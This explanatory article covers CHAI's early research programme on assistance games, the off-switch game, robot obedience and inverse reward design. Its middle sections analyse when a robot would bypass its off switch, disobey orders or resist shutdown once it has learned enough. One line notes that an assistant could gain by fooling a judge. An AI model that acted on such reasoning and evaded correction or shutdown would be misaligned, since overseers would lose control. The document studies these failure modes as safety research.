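# The Center for Human-Compatible AI's 2018 Progress Report

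## The report and the centre it describes

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, that works on the safety of artificial intelligence. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, launched it in August 2016 with colleagues at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. It aims to turn AI research towards systems that people can keep under control, even when those systems make decisions as well as people do or better. The centre occasionally publishes progress reports on its papers, students, events and plans. The 2018 report dates from when the centre's main ideas were a year or two old and it had one main funder.

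### The document and its successors

No public copy of the 2018 report has been found, so its exact title, authors, length and contents are unknown. This account relies instead on grant pages, announcements and papers from 2016 to 2019, and on later progress reports where they cover earlier work. In 2026 the website menu above CHAI's *The Rise of Robots* (2016), an old news item, lists only one annual report, for May 2022 to May 2023. A 2018 report does not appear in Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, an outside chronology, or among the news items CHAI posted in the second half of 2018. These absences don't prove much, because the chronology stops in April 2018 and a report for donors may have been circulated by email.

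The report is usually described as covering the centre's second and third years, which probably means the calendar years 2017 and 2018, with 2016 as the first. Counted from the launch, the third year ran to August 2019, which a 2018 report could not have covered.

The later reports give some idea of the form. Russell's *Progress Report* (2020), co-written with the centre's staff and dated 30 September, is 38 pages long and covers the centre's first four years, including the period covered by the 2018 report. Russell's *CHAI Progress Report* (2022) is 17 pages long and covers July 2020 to December 2021. It reprints the 2020 introduction almost word for word, including the phrase about the first four years and a reference to a "Future Plans" section that is missing from the 2022 table of contents. Russell's *Progress Report* (2023), dated 31 May, starts from May 2022, so no report covers January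 to April 2022. There is no sign of a later report as of late 2026.

These reports are fairly clearly written for donors. CHAI is funded mainly by gifts, and the 2020 report reflects this with citation counts for former students, a list of the prizes won by Russell's book *Human Compatible*, and admiring comments from Turing Award winners. Such reports are good evidence of what the centre did, but weaker evidence of how much it mattered.

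### The launch

Two months before the centre opened, Russell (2016), in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, answered people who dismiss the risk from superintelligent machines. Some say we could always switch such a machine off, and Russell replied that the machine would have thought of that too. To others, who say such machines will never exist, he offered an example from physics. Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The example shows that confident experts can be wrong, but it leaves open whether superintelligent machines are on the way.

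When the centre launched, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) included a statement Russell had given to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had already funded some of the work. Russell called the centre a "serious attack" on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom had named the essential task of our age. Russell also admitted that the work was at a very early stage. The modest practical hope was to find some excellent PhD students and postdocs and start training them.

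Seven other professors joined as co-investigators and collaborators. Six were computer scientists: Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. The seventh, Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, works on psychology and cognitive science. His work fits the centre's approach because a machine that learns from human behaviour needs a theory of how humans behave.

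The money came mostly from Open Philanthropy (2016), a grantmaker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It recommended $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. Russell estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year, so the grant would cover between half and three quarters of the first year's spending and about a sixth of yearly spending at full size. Russell also had roughly $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but most of that was already set aside for other uses. An application to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million was pending, but Open Philanthropy expected stiff competition and decided not to wait for the result.

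Open Philanthropy funded the centre mainly to help build the field of AI safety, rather than to get any particular theorem proved. It expected an academic centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps move into it, to give those already in the field more time for the work, and to help establish the subject within mainstream machine learning. It also thought Russell was more focused on these risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. Berkeley staff reviewed the funder's page about the grant before it was published, so the page is unlikely to be harsh. More unusually, the funder recorded a forecast, giving a 50% chance that two years later the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers. The two years ended in August 2018, within the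 period the progress report covers. By then the centre was also working with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI, 2017), a nonprofit that hires staff and buys services for university researchers.

### A wrong objective and an uncertain machine

Suppose a household robot has the job of keeping the kitchen worktop clear. Its builder has to state the job as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome or state, which the robot then acts to maximise. The builder's rule subtracts one point for every object on the worktop. A clumsy robot is harmless with this rule, because it carries cups to the dishwasher and gets stuck on most other things. A more dexterous robot also clears away the bread dough that is rising, the pills that somebody set out for the morning and the passport for tomorrow's flight. An even more capable robot locks the kitchen door so that fewer objects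 appear. The rule was wrong from the start, but it did no harm while the robot was too clumsy to follow it fully.

This is the problem CHAI set itself. In the 2020 report, Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model", in which the designer fixes an objective and the machine takes it as complete and correct. His example is social media, where systems that choose what about half the world's population sees each day pursue fixed objectives such as user "engagement". Russell blames these systems for pushing people towards extremes, but gives no data for this. The example works without that claim, because a fixed engagement target describes a machine that holds attention however much it harms the user, which nobody at these companies set out to build.

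Adding exceptions for dough, pills and passports wouldn't fix the kitchen rule, because the list of exceptions has no end. CHAI proposes that builders stop treating the objective as something they can finish writing. Instead, the machine's objective would be to help people bring about the future they prefer. The machine would be explicitly uncertain what those preferences are and would use human behaviour as evidence about them.

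The evidence part is where inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) comes in. In ordinary reinforcement learning a machine starts from a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well. IRL runs the other way and infers, from how someone behaves, the reward function that the person is pursuing. Suppose the robot considers only two possibilities: either its owner wants everything off the worktop, or its owner wants only the dirty things off. Before it has watched anybody, it gives each a probability of one half. That is its prior. One evening the owner washes the plates and leaves the bowl of dough alone. An owner who wanted everything gone might do that one time in ten, out of forgetfulness, while an owner who minded only about dirty things would do it nine times in ten. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability after the evidence:

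P(dirty things only | bowl stays) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

A second evening of the same kind raises it to about 0.99. It never reaches 1, so the robot always has some reason to ask before it does anything it can't undo. In CHAI's own version, which it first published as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and now calls an assistance game, the owner takes an active part. The person and the machine share one reward function, only the person knows it, and both act with that in mind.

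The centre calls its goal "provably beneficial AI", meaning systems that can be shown mathematically, under stated assumptions, to serve people's preferences. In the 2023 report, Russell says it is not enough for a system to seem to work, because one must be able to prove that it will work in unexpected situations as well as expected ones. CHAI researchers had just illustrated the problem with Go programs of superhuman strength, which had looked about as reliable as software gets. The researchers beat them with a simple strategy that, according to Russell, no human player would fall for.

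Still, a proof guarantees its conclusion only when its assumptions hold. A theorem about the kitchen robot would have to assume that the owner's real wishes are among the possibilities the robot considers, and that the owner's behaviour reflects them in roughly the way the robot supposes. If the owner leaves the bowl because it is too heavy to lift, the robot becomes nearly certain, after watching for two evenings, of something for which it has no good evidence. CHAI calls this kind of error in the machine's model misspecification. Russell is open about the limit, and the 2020 text claims provable benefit only "under some conditions". No theorem can establish how often real kitchens or real governments meet those conditions.

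### From the plans of 2016 to those of 2020

The earliest statement of the centre's research priorities is a list of four topics that Open Philanthropy published with the grant. The first is learning people's values from several kinds of source, including text and video. The second is objectives that depend on vague or partly hidden terms, such as "health" and "death". A robot nurse can't measure health directly with a sensor, and doctors don't fully agree on where it begins. The third is the structure of human values, given that people have limited powers of thought and contradict themselves. For example, a chess player who blunders away a queen did not want to lose it. The fourth covers conceptual questions about what an ideal system of values would look like, how to trade one person's interests against another's, and whether values stay stable over the long run.

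The centre's papers show what it worked on in 2017 and 2018. Russell's selection of the main outputs in the 2020 report, which leaves out the Cornell and Michigan groups, includes seven papers dated 2017 or 2018. Six deal with one person and one machine. They cover when a robot should accept being switched off or obey an order, how it should interpret a reward function that its designer got slightly wrong, how to solve assistance games faster, and how to allow for a person's false beliefs about how the world works. The seventh is about several people who share one AI system and hold different beliefs. None is about several independent machines. If the 2018 report's priorities matched this work, they were narrower than the 2016 list and much more technical.

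By September 2020 the plans had broadened again, and much of the 2016 list appeared under a single heading, on the social and human sciences. To account for human inconsistency, CHAI wanted to improve on the Boltzmann model, a standard formula in which people choose better options more often than worse ones but not always. Russell objected that the formula ignores how much more accurate people are when a decision is easy. The plans also still covered trade-offs among people, now with harder cases such as decisions that change how many people will exist, or preferences that are sadistic or depend on being better off than the neighbours. The old question about stable values had become more serious, because the basic version of CHAI's model assumes that preferences don't change, and Russell conceded that a machine built on it might change them. For example, a robot that can't work out how its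 owner likes the kitchen could, in principle, persuade the owner to like it bare.

The 2020 plans no longer treat learning from text and video as a separate topic. They contain a broader question about the natural form for information on preferences, with some attention to what human-labelled training data already carries. Nothing in them follows up the puzzle about vague terms like "health", which is a pity, since most people would use such terms to say what they want from a machine.

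Several things are new, including the risk from AI systems that different companies build for different groups of people and that then interact in ways nobody planned. Russell credits this concern to a 2020 survey of existential risk by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, so it probably became a priority only after the 2018 report. Critch had become CHAI's first research scientist in March 2018. Embedded agency is another addition. Textbook models place the machine outside the world it acts on, but a real machine's computations are part of that world, and it may be able to tamper with its own sensors to give itself rewards it hasn't earned. Russell hoped to work on this with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Embedded agency is not among the five research areas that Russell names in 2023, which are assistance games, cooperation, recommender systems, the robustness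 of deep learning and the social effects of AI.

The 2020 plans also include making the new model practical, because Russell doubts that AI researchers will give up the standard model until they see convincing evidence that something else can replace it in practice. This work involves rebuilding search, planning and reinforcement learning to work with an uncertain objective, then trying the result on recommender systems, digital assistants or financial advice.

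The 2020 order, though, starts with the basic theory of assistance games, which the 2016 list does not name. Russell's open questions there include how a machine should act when it is much less capable than the person it serves, about as capable, or much more capable, and when it should learn what people want instead of copying what they do. He also asks whether choosing the machine's prior unavoidably involves a trade-off between usefulness and safety. A kitchen robot that starts out almost sure of its owner's wishes is useful from the first day but hard to correct if it is wrong, while one that starts out knowing almost nothing about them is easy to correct but has to ask about even minor details.

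## Why a machine unsure of its goal would accept being switched off

CHAI's researchers thought that a robot that learns only by watching its owner would make a poor helper. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found two faults in using standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) this way. The first is that a robot that adopts whatever reward function it infers from a person's morning routine will start getting coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of serving the person's reward. The second, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person simply does the job well. Someone who makes coffee efficiently doesn't show the robot where the spare beans are or what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate. When people want a helper to learn, they also explain things, and the helper asks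 questions.

### The assistance game

To make room for teaching and asking, the 2016 paper turned the problem into a game for two players, a person and a robot. It has these parts:

- a set of world states, such as everything that might be on the worktop;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the robot;
- a rule giving the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions;
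- a reward function that depends on the state, both actions and a hidden parameter θ, which stands for what the person wants;
- a prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

Only the person sees θ. In each round both players see the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that makes the expected total reward as large as possible. (*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a forum post, puts the later change of name to "assistance game" down to a clash with the meaning of "cooperative" in game theory.)

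The shared reward gives both the person and the robot a reason to communicate. A wrong guess by the robot lowers the reward for both, so the person benefits from teaching it. The robot has reason to watch closely, try things out or ask, even without a separate bonus for good questions.

In the paper's example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially knows only that θ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person working alone would make two staples. But a robot that sees two staples, and assumes the person is working as if alone, learns only that θ is below 0.5. It makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each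 instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. In the optimal solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, while someone working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching by demonstration on a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. Demonstrations chosen to teach the robot worked better on every measure than those that just performed the task efficiently. But the demonstrator was an algorithm, and the theory assumes that the demonstrator and robot can agree on their policies beforehand, which the researchers acknowledge is infeasible with real people.

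### A cheaper way to solve it

The 2016 paper had proved that the game reduces to a planning problem for one imaginary coordinator who doesn't know θ. At each step the coordinator picks an action for the robot and a rule for the person that gives an action for every possible θ. The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of possible goals. With three actions each and six possible goals, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules for the person, so the coordinator has 3 × 729 = 2,187 options at every step.

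*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows that the planner can skip nearly all of these rules. A Bellman update calculates a plan's current value from the values one step later. By the time the planner reaches a given step, it has already computed how the robot would respond to each thing the person might do. The person knows θ, so the planner can calculate the person's best action for each θ and discard the rest. It then has to compare only the robot's three actions, and the paper proves that the answer is still optimal.

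The test was a cooking game in which the robot doesn't know which recipe the person has in mind. With two ingredients and two recipes, the old method took 4.4 seconds and the new one took 0.07. With three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11, which is about 3,500 times faster. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved six recipes in 0.3 seconds. These problems are still small, although one version, which the team solved with related methods, had about 10 billion states.

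The new update also dropped the assumption that the person never makes mistakes. It needs only a known formula, such as the Boltzmann model, for how the person's choices depend on the value of each option. This assumption is weaker, but the formula still has to be correct.

Signalling appeared in the solutions to bigger games. Suppose a person and a robot are making either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the robot has started with the meat. A person who wants soup goes straight for the tomatoes. A person who wants a sandwich does nothing, which wastes a turn but shows the robot that they don't want soup. IRL can't use such signals, and in versions of this game it failed to produce the right dish up to half the time. In another simulation, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time when the person taught in this way, even if the person made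 some mistakes. When the person acted as if alone, the pair succeeded about 70% of the time, or 40% if the person also made mistakes.

A pilot study with 12 people gave weaker support. The robot trained on the assistance game was only marginally better overall (p = 0.08) and had a clear advantage only with five recipes. Ten of the 12 preferred it, but the experimenters had told them which robot expected to be taught.

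*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains in general why plain IRL can fail to identify a person's goal. If every action that suits one goal also suits another, even a perfectly rational person pursuing the first goal cannot act in a way that rules out the second. In the cooking game, a person who wants a sandwich might next add meat or bread, and one who wants soup might add any of the three ingredients. If the robot sees bread, a 50% belief in the sandwich rises to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), or 60%, and goes no higher. The 2026 paper links this limit to a machine's failure to accept correction. It proposes instead that the two players reason about each other within a single round, and it gives conditions under which this recovers an optimal solution of the whole game.

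### The off switch

Any machine with a fixed goal has some reason to protect itself, since it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), from the team behind the assistance game, uses a smaller model to study whether doubt about the goal could remove that reason. The robot is considering one action, but doesn't know the action's value to the person, U. It can act at once, bypassing the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or press the switch.

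Acting is worth the average of U, written E[U]. If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, waiting is worth E[π(U) × U]. The incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and the better of the other two choices:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

A person who never errs allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting then keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with zero, so Δ can't be negative. If the robot thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible, Δ is above zero and waiting is strictly the best choice. This depends on the person's decision carrying information about U. The robot would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to lightning that was as likely to cut its power before a good action as before a bad one.

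Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to a person who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Now let the person make the wrong decision with probability e, whichever way the truth lies. The good action survives with probability 1 − e and the bad one slips through with probability e:

value of deferring = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

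This beats acting only when e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure of the +10, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the limit falls to 0.05. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the limit equals the robot's chance of being wrong, so the more confident the robot is, the fewer people it should defer to. A larger possible loss raises the limit. If the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −10, the robot that is 95% sure should defer to anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time.

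A robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car is rightly certain of its goal and the toddler can't judge its driving. But a badly built car could be just as certain. Designers can't simply make the robot more uncertain, because there is a trade-off between usefulness and safety, which Russell was still asking about in 2020. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had many actions to choose from.

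These calculations assumed a bell-shaped belief about U and one particular model of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped both assumptions and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics of its beliefs. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) modelled an error-prone person who sends the machine messages about their preferences, and studied what changes when sending messages carries a penalty. They again found that the machine leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences, though the error limits above show that this uncertainty is not always enough.

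### Orders a robot should ignore

Switching a robot off is a single order, but a working robot would receive many. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a long series of orders. In each round, a simulated person orders one of ten actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. Each action has ten numerical features, and the person's hidden preferences are the weights on those features. The person usually orders good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that scores highest under its estimate.

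Disobeying orders helps when the person giving them is fallible and the robot's model is correct. The paper proves that an ideal robot of this kind never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. All of the gain comes from disobedience, because a robot that follows every order can't outperform the person giving them. As the robot learned, it obeyed less, until it followed only the orders that were best. Careless people eventually gained the most from such a robot, but the robot took longer to learn from them.

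But if the robot's model leaves out a feature the person cares about, the robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. For example, if the kitchen robot's model covered dirt and clutter but not baking, an order to leave the dough alone would look to the robot like a mistake. Extra, irrelevant features do much less harm. They make the robot more obedient, and it still eventually does better than one that always obeys.

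More surprisingly, a wrong estimate of how error-prone the person is changed the behaviour of the theoretically ideal robot, but not that of a cruder one that just picks the weights under which the orders are most likely. The cruder robot is also at least as likely to obey a first order as any other robot of this type, and Milli and colleagues used this to design a test. The robot obeys for ten rounds, then calculates what share of the orders it would have followed had each come first. If the share is well below 100%, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. In the simulations, this helped when features were missing and did no harm in the long run when none were. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should err on the side of obedience for now. That seems sensible, although the people in these experiments make only the kind of errors the formula allows.

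### A bug in the reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a paper funded by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a much worse fault than missing features. Suppose a risky action is really worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty robot then values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever it learns about θ. It is still uncertain about θ, as the theory requires, but this no longer affects its choice. In the 5% of cases where the bug is present and θ is 1, the person loses 50, which takes 2.5 off the average. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is below zero whatever strategy the person uses, and they would be better off without the robot.

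Adding an off switch changes nothing, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. Hard-coding the robot to obey the switch works and raises the average to 0.9, but the faulty robot will bypass the point where people can press the switch if it can. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably help either. If the reward is large, the robot shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly matches what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, the result depends on whether avoiding the switch carries a small penalty or a small bonus.

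Carey also found a gap in the obedience test. If a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same label, it will predict the person's orders perfectly and then take the bad action forever.

One answer is to make the robot doubt its reward formula as well. Carey replied that reasoning over every possible world and every possible set of values is intractable, so real systems will rely on shortcuts, which would have to be free of bugs. The best reply is Carey's own proposal of a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and is simple enough for programmers to verify. The system would also need a slight incentive to keep the module, even when much else in the system is wrong. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game. On this view, uncertainty is a backup to the module. However, the 2017 paper does not build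 the module, and its examples show how hard it is to get the incentive right.

### When there is nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI has an objection that applies even without a typing error. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a machine that has learned to make paperclips in people's favourite colour but doesn't know what that colour is. When people try to switch it off, the machine has some reason to let them, since they know something it doesn't. But it could also resist, find out that the colour is red, and then make red paperclips for ever. Once it has learned everything people can tell it, their wish to stop it gives it no new information. MIRI calls this problem "fully updated deference".

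In the off-switch game, a robot that is 99.9% sure defers only to people who err less than once in a thousand decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted a related limitation in 2016. In their model, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information, and they warned that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

Richard Ngo, who had once included assistance games in a curriculum, was more critical. He argued that specifying a rule that converges on a good goal is just another way of specifying a good goal, and that the uncertainty is a distraction. In an exchange printed by Astral Codex Ten, Russell answered this kind of complaint by saying that writing down a square-root algorithm and proving it correct is real progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky accepted that a rule for learning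 human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves, but he did not accept that this helps with shutdown. He argued that a machine with a slightly wrong rule would still best serve its own goal by extracting what it needs from people and carrying on. Russell maintained that the machine would let people switch it off because it starts from a weak prior and its beliefs converge only gradually.

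The best reply to Yudkowsky probably concedes more than Russell did. If the truth was among the possibilities the machine considered, and it has learned everything relevant, it will resist only those shutdowns that people would regret. It also has good reason to take its time, because with a long future at stake, even a tiny chance of discovering a serious mistake justifies a long delay. But Yudkowsky is right about a machine that never considered the truth as a possibility, and people might not be able to tell the two machines apart until they tried to switch one off.

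### When the machine knows more

The original off-switch game also assumed that the person knows everything the robot knows. CHAI's own researchers dropped this assumption in Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their main example an assistant has a piece of code for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

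| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. This is worth 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, since the worst the older code can do is fail harmlessly. This is worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, more than any other pair of policies. So a correctly specified assistant serving a perfectly rational person sometimes bypasses the off switch, and the person is better off on average.

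If either side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely make all the decisions. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less, and so can letting the two exchange a limited number of messages, because better information can allow a more effective division of labour in which the assistant asks less often. If the assistant reports everything it knows, however, it can safely always defer. Garber and colleagues unrealistically assumed that there is only one decision and that consulting the person takes no time or effort. Their result still poses a problem for oversight, because a person who sees the assistant act without asking can't tell whether it is being efficient or has a faulty goal.

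*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps, at each of which the AI either acts or asks. The off-switch game is the special case with one step and an overseer who can only approve the action or stop it. In the extended model, the AI asks because of the rewards it has learned, whereas the original game relied on built-in uncertainty about what the person wants. This approach may be easier to train, but it again depends on the designer to choose the right rewards.

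### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Most earlier work on assistance games used about ten possible goals or fewer, which made it easy to dismiss. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistance game in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player builds a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, from a plan that the assistant can't see. The player and the assistant both gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed, and both lose a point for each one wrongly placed or removed.

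PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers got slightly better results by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but they noted that this could be dangerous because the assistant would then benefit from stopping the player from building. AssistanceZero keeps the shared reward and separates guessing from acting. One part of a neural network predicts the finished house, another predicts the player's next move, and a search like the one in the Go program AlphaZero uses both predictions to plan.

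The method also needs a model of the player. The team recorded 18 building sessions with five people and built the model by combining imitation of those people with planning. With this simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, as developers do in an early stage of training chatbots, built 3% and saved the player about four actions.

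Real players then built the same house alone, with each assistant, and with a human expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to correction, since it often removed the remaining wrong blocks after a player broke one or two. This is good evidence that assistance games can work well beyond toy kitchens. It is weaker evidence that they beat current methods, because the team did not test the full training process used for chatbots, which includes learning from human ratings. The study also did not test whether the assistant would accept being switched off.

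Laidlaw and colleagues also sketched a version for language models. The messages in a conversation would be the actions, and a written description of the user's task would be the hidden parameter. One language model would play the user, and another, which could see the description, would judge whether the assistant had done the task. The assistant would get no reward for merely convincing the user that it had done the task. It would therefore have less reason to deceive the user and more reason to ask questions, though it would still gain by fooling the judge.

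## Learning what people want from imperfect evidence

The machine in an assistance game learns from what a person does, but engineers usually write a reward function and adjust it until the machine behaves well. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggested in *Inverse Reward Design* that the machine should treat the finished function as further evidence of what the designer wants, because it is a proxy that the designer has checked in only a few settings.

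### A reward function as a clue

In the paper's example, Alice is building a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects it to encounter only dirt and grass, so she tests it on a map with nothing else and picks weights that produce good routes there. When the robot later encounters lava, it may drive straight in if it follows the proxy literally, because Alice never set a penalty for lava.

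Hadfield-Menell's team gave the robot one assumption about Alice. The better a proxy makes the robot behave on the training map, as judged by her true reward, the more likely she is to write that proxy:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true reward that the robot would earn on the training map by following the proxy, and β is how good a designer the robot takes Alice to be. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over true rewards:

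P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(true reward) × exp(β × V) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(β × V) over every proxy Alice could have written. Dividing by Z stops a candidate reward from looking probable just because it gives high scores to all behaviour.

The true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Alice's proxy keeps the robot off the grass in training, so candidate rewards that favour grass become less likely. But no route on the training map crosses lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero. It therefore affects neither V nor Z, and the robot's belief about lava doesn't change.

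To act on that belief, the team's robot scores each route by the worst reward function in a sample from its posterior. Suppose the direct route takes six steps, one of them across lava, and the detour takes ten. The robot loses a point per step, and its posterior gives equal probability to lava being worth +10, 0 or −10. Lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward would take the direct route, which scores −6 against −10 for the detour. The team's robot scores the direct route at −16 and takes the detour. The researchers admitted that it would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

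A less obvious difficulty with worst-case planning is that rewards are only relative. If one option happens to be the zero point, the planner chooses it unless another option scores higher under every candidate reward. The team tried several reference points and got the best results by comparing each route with the robot's typical behaviour in training, though they expected the best reference point to vary with the situation.

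The experiments used simulated maps on which lava covered 5% of the test terrain and none of the training terrain. When the robot had a lava sensor whose weight Alice had never needed to set, it reliably avoided the lava. It also coped when two sensors that had always agreed in training registered lava differently, one as target and the other as grass. In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 raw numbers for each square. The method still worked well if the proxy used those numbers directly. If a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse, because the classifier was fairly likely to label some lava as target.

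The researchers set the proxies themselves or drew them at random, and no outside designers took part. The formula also treats a designer's mistakes as independent, but a real designer may make the same mistake every time.

### Asking the designer

Avoiding everything unfamiliar is a poor long-term policy, and the 2017 paper suggested that the robot ask its designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) worked out which questions to ask. Its example is an assistant that buys flights. Alice adjusts the assistant's reward function until it picks a $7 nonstop flight, and thinks she is done. But she also dislikes overnight flights, which she forgot to specify because the assistant never wrongly picked one. Her final proxy reward function shows that the $7 flight is the best one available, but not how she would rank the others.

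The assistant offers the user two deliberately incomplete reward functions. One would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight but prefers the second, so the assistant learns that avoiding a night flight matters more to her than saving $2. If there are five possible reward functions, learning only which is best distinguishes five cases, while enough pairwise comparisons can reveal the whole ranking, which has 120 possible orders.

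The assistant picks the question with the largest expected gain in information:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | true reward)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term raises the score of questions whose answer the assistant can't predict. The second lowers the score of questions that Alice couldn't answer reliably. If two rewards are equally likely and each would lead Alice to a different, definite answer, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If she would choose her answer by coin toss whichever reward was true, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0.

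Alice can either choose from a short list of reward functions or tune one or a few weights while the rest stay fixed. In simulations with flights and with a grid of hot and cold objects, small random questions led to better choices in new settings than the original method after as few as five rounds. Well-chosen questions did much better than random ones. Building each list one item at a time took little computation and worked as well as searching through 10,000 random lists. Simple questions also let the assistant infer complicated preferences, including hundreds of interactions between features.

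These gains probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat, because the simulated designer made errors at exactly the rate that the assistant assumed. The method also does not solve the lava problem. Alice answers by comparing behaviour in the training setting, so her answers can't show the weight of something that never appears there. Mindermann and Shah's team hoped to address this by designing the training settings as well.

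### Goals and mistakes look alike

All of these methods rely on a formula for human error. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, showed that without such a formula, a machine can't learn both a person's goals and their irrationality from behaviour.

People with opposite goals can act the same way if their beliefs also differ. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a strong hand instead of folding. She may want Bob's money and believe, from the cards, that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, from his confident play, that he is ahead.

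More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann split behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions and includes any biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. The owner who leaves the dough on the worktop might want nothing and act from blind habit, might want precisely to perform each action they perform, or might hate every one of those actions and always choose what they like least.

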